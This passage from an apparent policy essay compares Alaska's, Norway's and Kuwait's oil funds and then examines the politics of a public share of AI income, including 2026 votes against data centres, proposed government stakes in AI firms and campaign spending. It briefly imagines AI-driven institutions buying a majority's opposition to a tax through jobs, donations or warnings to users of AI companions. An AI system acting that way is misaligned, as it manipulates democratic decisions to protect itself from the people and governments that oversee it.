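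The oil price collapsed in 2014. Alaska had no personal income tax or state sales tax to replace the lost revenue, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends. Each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law containing the formula sent the money to residents automatically, so the governor had nothing to veto. The state supreme court unanimously disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance. The 1976 amendment made an exception for deposits into the fund, but not for dividends. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend each year, like spending on schools or police, and the governor can veto it.

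Since 2017, Alaska's legislature has set the amount of the Permanent Fund dividend in budget negotiations, as the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702* (2024) explains. The dividend formula is still law but no longer determines what people get.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per person | $1,114 | $3,284 | $1,312 | $1,702 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
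| Energy relief included | None | About $650 | None | $298 | None | $200 |

Alaska elects its legislature in even years. Payments averaged about $2,060 in the three election years and $1,140 in the other three. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) also notes this pattern. High oil prices explain part of the difference, especially in 2022.

The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The latest payment was $1,200, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026), but $200 of that was energy relief. The ordinary dividend was again $1,000, which was worth even less than the year before because of inflation. Meanwhile, the fund gained almost $9 billion.

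The money that residents no longer receive mostly pays for public services. The fund transferred $3.8 billion to the state in its last financial year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators could spend freely. The 2025 dividend cost $685 million, or 18 per cent of the transfer. Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900 per person, which would have taken roughly 70 per cent of it.

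A lower dividend works like a tax of the same amount on everyone. When the dividend falls by $1,000, a family of four loses $4,000, which is 10 per cent of a $40,000 income but only 1 per cent of a $400,000 income. An income tax would have cost richer families more. But legislators would have had to introduce one, whereas they could cut the dividend by approving less money for it.

### Norway's spending rule

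The Norwegian state takes most of the profit from the country's oil and gas through a 78 per cent tax rate and its own stakes in the fields. It puts its net oil income into a national fund, which pays no individual dividend. The fund passed 20 trillion kroner (about $2 trillion) in 2025, or roughly $350,000 per inhabitant, almost three times as much as in Alaska. It invests only abroad and owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Nvidia and Microsoft are among its largest holdings, so Norwegians already have a public stake in AI.

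A spending rule from 2001 limits how much of Norway's oil fund the government can use. Over time, the gap between government spending and non-oil revenue should equal the fund's expected return after inflation. Governments first estimated this return at 4 per cent and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. With 20 trillion kroner in the fund, the government can spend about 600 billion a year more than it raises elsewhere, or just over 100,000 kroner per person. It can spend more in a recession and should adjust spending gradually if the fund's value suddenly changes.

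The payout rate has a large effect on a fund's size over time. Alaska's fund pays out 5 per cent a year, calculated on its average value over several years. If two funds each earned 4 per cent a year after inflation and received no new money, one that paid out 3 per cent a year would be 22 per cent larger after twenty years, while one that paid out 5 per cent would be 18 per cent smaller.

Norway's rule isn't in the constitution, so a majority in parliament could abandon it. It has lasted because most parties supported it from the start, which made it harder for any of them to win votes by promising to spend the fund. The populist Progress Party opposed the rule for years but accepted it when it entered government in 2013.

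Norway also kept taxing its people. Its standard sales tax is 25 per cent, and oil money covers only about a fifth to a quarter of government spending. Norwegians still pay for most of what their government does, which may help explain why the fund has not had the effect Martínez found for Colombia's royalties. Parliament sets the fund's broad policy, while a branch of the central bank manages the investments and publishes every holding.

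### Kuwait's benefits without control

Kuwait's citizens get free health care and schooling, cheap electricity and help with housing. About four-fifths of employed citizens work for the state. The state set up its investment fund in 1953. Kuwaiti law forbids the fund's managers to publish its size, but outsiders estimate that it holds about $1 trillion.

Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family depended on local merchants for money and had to listen to them. Ross cites the political scientist Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to local merchants. Kuwait later got an elected parliament that could question ministers and block laws, but the emir appointed the government and could dissolve parliament. In May 2024 he did so and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

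Kuwaitis' benefits depend on their rulers. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500. Officially the gift marked national anniversaries, but it also resembles the transfers that rulers make in Acemoglu and Robinson's model when they face a threat of revolt. Since 2024 the government has taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, leaving their claims to state jobs and benefits in doubt.

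Citizens make up about a third of Kuwait's population. Foreigners do most of the work in private companies and receive wages but almost no share of the oil wealth. Kuwait's government can therefore do without its citizens' labour as well as their taxes, yet it still supports them generously. This is evidence against the fear that a government will abandon people once it stops needing their work. But the support depends on the ruler and doesn't extend to everyone who lives there.

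### Which institutions protected people's share

| | Norway | Alaska | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government before large oil income | Yes | Yes | No |
| How people benefit | Public services | Public services and an individual dividend | State jobs, services and subsidies |
| Who decides how much they get | Parliament | Legislature and governor | The emir and his government |
| What limits spending of the fund | Agreement between parties | Constitution protects the principal | Laws the emir can currently change without parliament |

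Having democracy before the windfall probably mattered most. Norwegians and Alaskans could already vote out a government that misused the money, while oil gave Kuwait's ruling family the means to rule without the merchants. This fits the finding that oil helps existing dictatorships more than it harms existing democracies. But Norway was also already fairly rich, and Alaska belongs to a larger democracy whose courts can overrule it. Elections may not be enough, though. Venezuela held competitive elections for forty years before Hugo Chávez used oil money to help entrench his rule, although its oil industry had developed under a dictator.

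In Alaska, protecting the fund didn't protect the payments from it. A constitutional right to the dividend would have prevented the 2016 cut. Individual ownership of shares in the fund might have prevented it too, because taking property is legally harder than reducing a benefit. But a guaranteed dividend would have forced Alaska to cut services or raise taxes when oil revenue fell. Norway protects neither the fund nor any payment in its constitution, so broad political agreement can sometimes substitute for constitutional protection.

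Visible payments helped Alaska's fund survive, as Hammond had hoped, but they did less to protect the dividend itself. Dunleavy won the 2018 election after promising much larger payments, but the legislature usually refused to approve them. Visible payments also tempt politicians to raise them before elections.

Independent management keeps politicians from using a fund to reward their friends, but it doesn't give the public control over the income. Kuwait's fund has lasted more than seventy years and helped pay to rebuild the country after Iraq invaded in 1990, but Kuwaitis still can't find out how large it is.

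### How AI income differs from oil income

Norway can tax oil profits at 78 per cent because companies that want Norwegian oil have to pump it in Norway. Few governments could tax AI companies as heavily, because those companies can build their data centres in countries with lower taxes.

Oil under the seabed or on public land belonged to the state before anyone extracted it, so Norway and Alaska could set their terms before private owners had built up fortunes from it. AI companies already have shareholders, who would lose money if the public took a stake and can pay lobbyists and lawyers to prevent it. The closest parallel is the nationalisations of the 1970s, when governments took oil assets from mostly foreign owners. Taking an industry from powerful owners at home could be harder.

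Norway can also protect itself against a fall in the oil price by investing in the rest of the world economy. A fund financed by AI income could diversify in this way only while AI was a modest part of the world economy. If AI systems eventually produced most of the world's output, the fund would have few other places to invest.

The most important difference is that every oil state still needs workers. Norway's oil industry employs a small part of its labour force, and most other Norwegians earn wages and pay taxes. Kuwait needs soldiers and police, and it needs foreigners to run its shops and building sites. Even the most extreme rentier states therefore can't show how a government would treat its people if machines did all this work.

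## Who sides with whom over the income from AI

Income from AI goes first to private owners, unlike income from Norway's and Alaska's oil, so a public share needs enough supporters to overcome the people who would lose money. Who supports a public share depends partly on who keeps the income. As long as human shareholders keep it, a larger public share moves money from large owners to everyone else. If AI-driven institutions keep it and pay no dividends, large shareholders receive no income from it either, and they have the same reason as laid-off workers to force a payout.

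### What each group stands to gain

| Group | Gains from a larger public share when | Might side with AI-driven institutions when |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | They have little income of their own | The institutions hire or pay them directly |
| Workers still in demand | The tax falls on capital and spares wages | AI-run firms are their best customers |
| Small shareholders | Their part of the public fund is worth more than the shares they lose | Their pensions come from AI-run funds that do pay out |
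| Large shareholders | They can no longer get dividends any other way | They control the votes and still receive the profits |
| AI companies | A small public stake protects them from harsher measures | They sell the institutions chips, models or computing |
| Governments | Wages no longer bring in enough tax | The institutions fund them or run services they can't replace |
| Towns with data centres | The money goes to the town itself | The institution is the largest local taxpayer |
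| People attached to an AI system | They need the payment as much as anyone else | They fear that a tax would shut the system down |

Whether workers side with each other depends on what is taxed. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, office workers' wages fall while electricians' wages rise. An electrician would lose from a wage tax used to compensate office workers, but could gain from a capital tax used to pay everyone. Unions divide in a similar way. Construction unions have often supported data centres because their members build them, while a union of office workers has no such jobs to gain.

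As a rough estimate, the Sanders bill would leave shareholders better off if they own less than about $41,000 of AI shares. Most Americans own far less than that. Shareholders would lose half the value of their AI shares, but each American's part of the $7 trillion fund would come to about $20,600. People couldn't sell their part of the fund, though, and a retired person might prefer $10,000 in a pension account to a larger claim that depends on Congress.

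An AI company might offer the public a small stake to avoid being forced to give up a large one. Giving up 5 per cent of its shares costs the owners a tenth as much as losing 50 per cent to a levy, so they gain on average if the offer lowers the chance of the levy by more than about ten percentage points.

Towns have a reason to bargain for themselves. A town of 10,000 people that hosts a data centre would get about 0.003 per cent of a national fund's payments, although its residents live with the noise and the power lines. The town also collects property tax from the data centre, and once its school budget depends on that tax, it has reason to defend the site's operator.

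Some people's loyalty may have little to do with money. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Those users wanted to keep a product, which is very different from defending an AI system's property. But an institution that ran a popular AI companion could warn its users that a new tax would force it to close.

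AI-driven institutions could also buy support, and they would need to buy it from only a majority of the public. In the first section's economy of 100 people, a 20 per cent tax on AI-held capital raises 6, or 0.06 for each person. An institution that gave 51 people slightly more than 0.06 each to oppose the tax would spend about 3.1 and save 6. Paying for votes is illegal, but jobs, donations and cheap services can have a similar effect.

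### What a self-interested majority would choose

Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard's *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981) predicts how much redistribution a democracy will vote for. In its model, everyone pays the same tax rate and the government divides the revenue equally. If people vote only on the rate, the rate preferred by the voter with the median income wins.

Suppose mean income is $m$, the median voter earns $y$, and a tax rate $t$ wastes $t^2/2$ of mean income because people work and invest less. Her income after tax and the equal payment is

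$$(1-t)\,y + \left(t-\frac{t^2}{2}\right)m$$

which is highest when

$$t = 1-\frac{y}{m}$$

The further the median falls below the mean, the higher the tax she wants. The table sets mean income at 100.

| | Median income of 60 | Median income of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate the median voter prefers | 40% | 90% |
| Income lost to waste, per person | 8 | 40.5 |
| Equal payment to everyone | 32 | 49.5 |
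| Median voter's income afterwards | 68 | 50.5 |
| Income afterwards of someone who earned 500 | 332 | 99.5 |

If the median income were 10, the majority would accept a loss of 40 per cent of total income, because they would bear hardly any of it. Full automation could easily produce such an income gap, since most people own little capital. In this model, democracy would protect the human majority without any special effort.

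The model fits American history badly. The top 1 per cent's share of income before taxes and transfers doubled between 1979 and 2022, but federal revenue showed no trend relative to GDP. Part of the reason is that poorer people vote less often. If the median person earns 60 but the median voter earns 80, the median voter prefers a tax of only 20 per cent. People also vote on immigration, war and abortion, and many doubt that the government would spend the money well.

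### How workers exposed to automation have voted

In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied industrial robots and voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. People's current jobs are a poor guide to how robots have affected them, because a welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a taxi appears unaffected. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before robots spread, then combined those estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots.

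The more exposed people were to robots, the more they supported radical-right parties, even after allowing for their attitudes to immigration and cultural change. These parties mostly promise to restrict immigration and protect national industry, and seldom propose taxing the owners of robots. Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found something similar in the United States. They estimated in *Political Machinery* (2018) that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if exposure to robots had stopped rising a few years earlier.

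Workers at risk from automation sometimes want more redistribution. Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda's *Automation and the Welfare State* (2019) found this in surveys from 17 European countries. But such surveys can't show that automation changed anyone's views, since people in routine jobs differ from others in many ways.

Experiments are better at isolating the effect, and they have found less support for redistribution. In three survey experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines*, Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation was affecting jobs. The information convinced them that machines threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Reading a paragraph is much milder than losing a job, so a wave of layoffs might still change people's views.

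In Spain, Aina Gallego and colleagues found in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022) that workers who worried about technology were more inclined to want the government to slow it down than to compensate those who lose from it. In Meltzer and Richard's model, voters can't choose to slow technology down because they vote only on a tax rate. Many American voters did choose this in 2026.

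### Votes against data centres

In April 2026, Port Washington, a Wisconsin town where developers were planning a large data centre, voted about two to one to restrict future ones. It was the first American referendum of its kind, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). Voters in Monterey Park, California, then passed a ban on data centres that later city councils can't undo. The industry's trade group told *Governing* that the ban signalled the area was closed for business.

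On 3 November, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures to restrict or oppose data centres and rejected 13 that favoured the industry (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Opponents lost only on a proposed review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota.

Opposition to data centres crossed party lines. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that by August, candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from projects their own leaders had courted for years. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters told exit pollsters they opposed a data centre nearby,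 but they still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

Many people cited worries about electricity bills and water. Participants in one pollster's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* connects the anger to inequality and technology companies' low taxes. If that is right, the votes were partly about distribution, although none of the 41 contests would have given anyone a share of AI profits.

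The White House made a deal with technology companies to protect consumers from higher electricity prices, while Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause all new data centres, according to Lawfare. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, has promised a moratorium there.

A moratorium on data centres could hurt the workers it is meant to protect. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the average worker loses if data centres and other capital are scarce, and a moratorium would make data centres scarcer. But the scenario takes the spread of AI as given, and a strict moratorium might slow that spread and save some jobs.

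### Offers of a public stake

In June 2026, both Sanders and President Trump supported public ownership of part of the AI industry. Trump told reporters that AI companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). He later promised that the public would become "very rich".

OpenAI had been encouraging this for some time, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly raised the idea with Trump in 2025. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing a plan for leading AI companies to put 5 per cent of their shares into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*), and the deal might have needed an act of Congress.

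At a payout of 5 per cent a year, OpenAI's shares would give each American about $6 a year. If every company the Sanders bill covers gave up 5 per cent of its shares, the fund would be worth about $700 billion by Sanders's valuation and could pay each American about $100 a year. The payments might grow a great deal, but at the start they wouldn't replace anyone's wages.

Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks about giving shares to the government, but its October 2025 policy paper had listed sovereign wealth funds among several options, along with taxes on computing power and help for workers who lose their jobs to automation. OpenAI's April 2026 paper combined a public wealth fund with a robot tax and a 32-hour working week at full pay. Neither company had made a binding commitment to pay for such measures.

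Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the fund would mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition. The companies would give up a little of their value, and the government would then profit when they did well. This suspicion is reasonable, but the protection would depend on how large the stake was and who controlled it. A government that got 0.1 per cent of its revenue from AI dividends would lose little by regulating the companies.

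The federal government has become a shareholder in other companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes holdings in chips, steel and minerals, but none in OpenAI or Anthropic. The largest is a stake of nearly 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the government paid $8.9 billion for the stake in August 2025, and its value rose to as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion. At $41 billion, the stake is worth about $120 for each American, and the $20 billion drop shows how unsteady a dividend based on a single company would be.

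In late November, Trump said he would have "loved" to take a stake in the chip maker Nvidia but worried about the legal problems. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the government should be a referee but now has money on some of the teams. He adds that the government bought its stakes without approval from Congress.

Democrats, who will control Congress from January, plan to investigate the deals, but some also see a use for the shares. In Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40—Democrats Have Plans for It*, a former Biden administration official calls stakes in the AI supply chain a possible "point of leverage" for a president who wants to regulate the industry. Public ownership therefore has supporters in both parties, but some hope for a partnership with AI companies while others want power over them. They could agree to create a fund and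 then disagree over how it should vote its shares.

### What AI companies' campaign money bought

The AI industry was divided over regulation in the 2026 campaign. Public First, a political group that Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei helped fund, wants stricter regulation and spent more than $63 million. The rival group Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants lighter rules and spent at least $54 million. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

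Leading the Future had 41 of its 48 candidates elected, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at competitive races and counted the cryptocurrency industry's groups together with the AI groups. The industries' side had lost nine of the twelve such races called by the next morning.

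The two groups' most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. After Bores lost, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, dropped a planned donation of another $25 million. Employees can therefore act as a separate group from their company's leaders, even though many of them own shares in it.

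This spending is weak evidence of who would support a public share of AI income, because the two groups were fighting over safety rules. A company can favour strict testing of its models and still oppose a tax on its profits. The Senate's rules will affect both issues. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes. This means 41 senators can block most new laws, although the Senate can pass some tax changes by a simple majority.

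Democrats won the midterms decisively. Several, including Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio, had campaigned against technology companies (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*). But the president's party usually loses midterms, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes. Hinojosa also beat Governor Greg Abbott even though Abbott had already turned against data centres and promised to stop issuing permits for them.

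### How much voters care

Polls differ widely on how much AI mattered in the election. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that only 1 per cent of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote. In an NBC News exit poll cited by Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23 per cent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor.

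The difference probably comes from the questions. A voter who has to choose one reason may choose prices, but still call data centres a major factor when asked about them directly. Buchanan's figure is more useful for judging whether AI can decide a national election at present, and the exit poll for judging what a candidate risks by supporting a local project.

Voters have clearer views about AI itself. Two-thirds told NBC's pollsters that it would do society more harm than good. Buchanan's respondents listed AI companies with health insurers and drug makers as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek webinar that young union members in Michigan feared spending years on skills that AI would make useless. Asked what politicians could offer them, Mamo admitted that there was no good set of answers yet.

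### Anthropic's share sale

Investors were rushing to buy AI shares while voters were rejecting data centres. In November 2026, Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in the largest share sale in history, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. It sold 956 million shares to the public at $83 each, and they closed 17 per cent higher on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

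One of Trammell and Patel's worries is that small investors can't buy into the fastest-growing companies. A stock market listing lets them do so, but on a small scale. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the offered shares for ordinary investors. That is at most about $16 billion, or roughly 1 per cent of the company. Spread over the whole population, it would be less than $50 each, and people without savings could buy none of it.

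The sale could still change the politics, because pension funds and index funds can now hold Anthropic's shares. A levy like Sanders's would therefore also reduce millions of retirement accounts, most of them only slightly. By the calculation above, those savers would gain more from a public fund than they would lose from the levy, but they would see the loss on their next statement. Governments would probably find it harder to take a stake in a company after it is listed, though easier to value and buy one.

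### Hall's threshold for a backlash

The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall argued in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026) that Americans were anxious about AI but had not yet begun a backlash, by which he means concrete demands for policies that punish the industry. AI was not among voters' top 20 issues. Bills in state legislatures mostly dealt with narrow matters such as workplace monitoring, and Democrats and Republicans disagreed when pollsters asked about specific economic policies.

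Hall predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. The figure comes from research on presidential elections, which finds that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. Two points would have been enough to reverse Trump's victory in 2024. Hall calls the threshold arbitrary, and the research covers ordinary recessions, in which output falls along with jobs. In an AI boom, unemployment would rise while the economy grew rapidly, and voters might be angrier because others were visibly getting rich.

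The effect could reach far beyond people who lose their jobs. Hall cites Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who found that voters judge the economy by how people like themselves are doing. A nurse with a secure job might change her vote because her son can't find his first job.

Hall also thinks that AI companies can't settle the terms in advance, for three reasons. Lasting bargains such as the New Deal came out of conflict with organised groups that could make demands. The public has little reason to accept terms written by the companies that cause the disruption and want to keep their position. Once layoffs begin, people will ask for far more than the companies have offered. Hall would rather the companies published data on how AI affects jobs and committed to sharing profits if unemployment passes a set level.

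Unemployment has since fallen, so the threshold has not been tested. The rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). Voters nevertheless made concrete demands against the industry, at least locally. Hall had set aside opposition to data centres, citing the blogger Matthew Yglesias's argument that it was mostly about not wanting large buildings nearby. Yglesias also doubts that hostility to AI will become a major national issue, although several AI executives privately expect it to by 2028.

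The November votes are hard to dismiss entirely. Forty of the 41 results went the same way, in places that vote for different parties, which suggests more than a series of local planning disputes. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats them as a proxy for fear about jobs. Hall's threshold looks too high for opposition to data centers, but it may still be right for demands about AI's income, which very few voters have made so far.

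Hall's third reason has held up well, and sooner than expected. In May, Hall saw no sign that Sanders's ideas would soon become concrete. Sanders published a bill in June, when few people had lost jobs to AI. In it he asked for half of the industry, ten times what OpenAI reportedly offered weeks later.

The historical reason is weaker. Alaska's Governor Hammond planned a dividend before Alaskans had organised to demand one. But he was an elected official sharing out public money, so his example shows that a government can act before a crisis but gives little reason to think a company could.

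A larger difficulty is that income can shift from labour to capital without a large rise in unemployment. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, unemployment is only 4.6 per cent in 2030, but labour's share of income is almost four percentage points lower than it would be without AI. The backlash Hall describes wouldn't start, and a profit-sharing promise tied to a two-point rise in unemployment wouldn't take effect. The automatic share purchases that Dynan and colleagues discuss depend on capital's share of income instead, so they could begin, provided Congress had already passed the law when few voters were asking for it.
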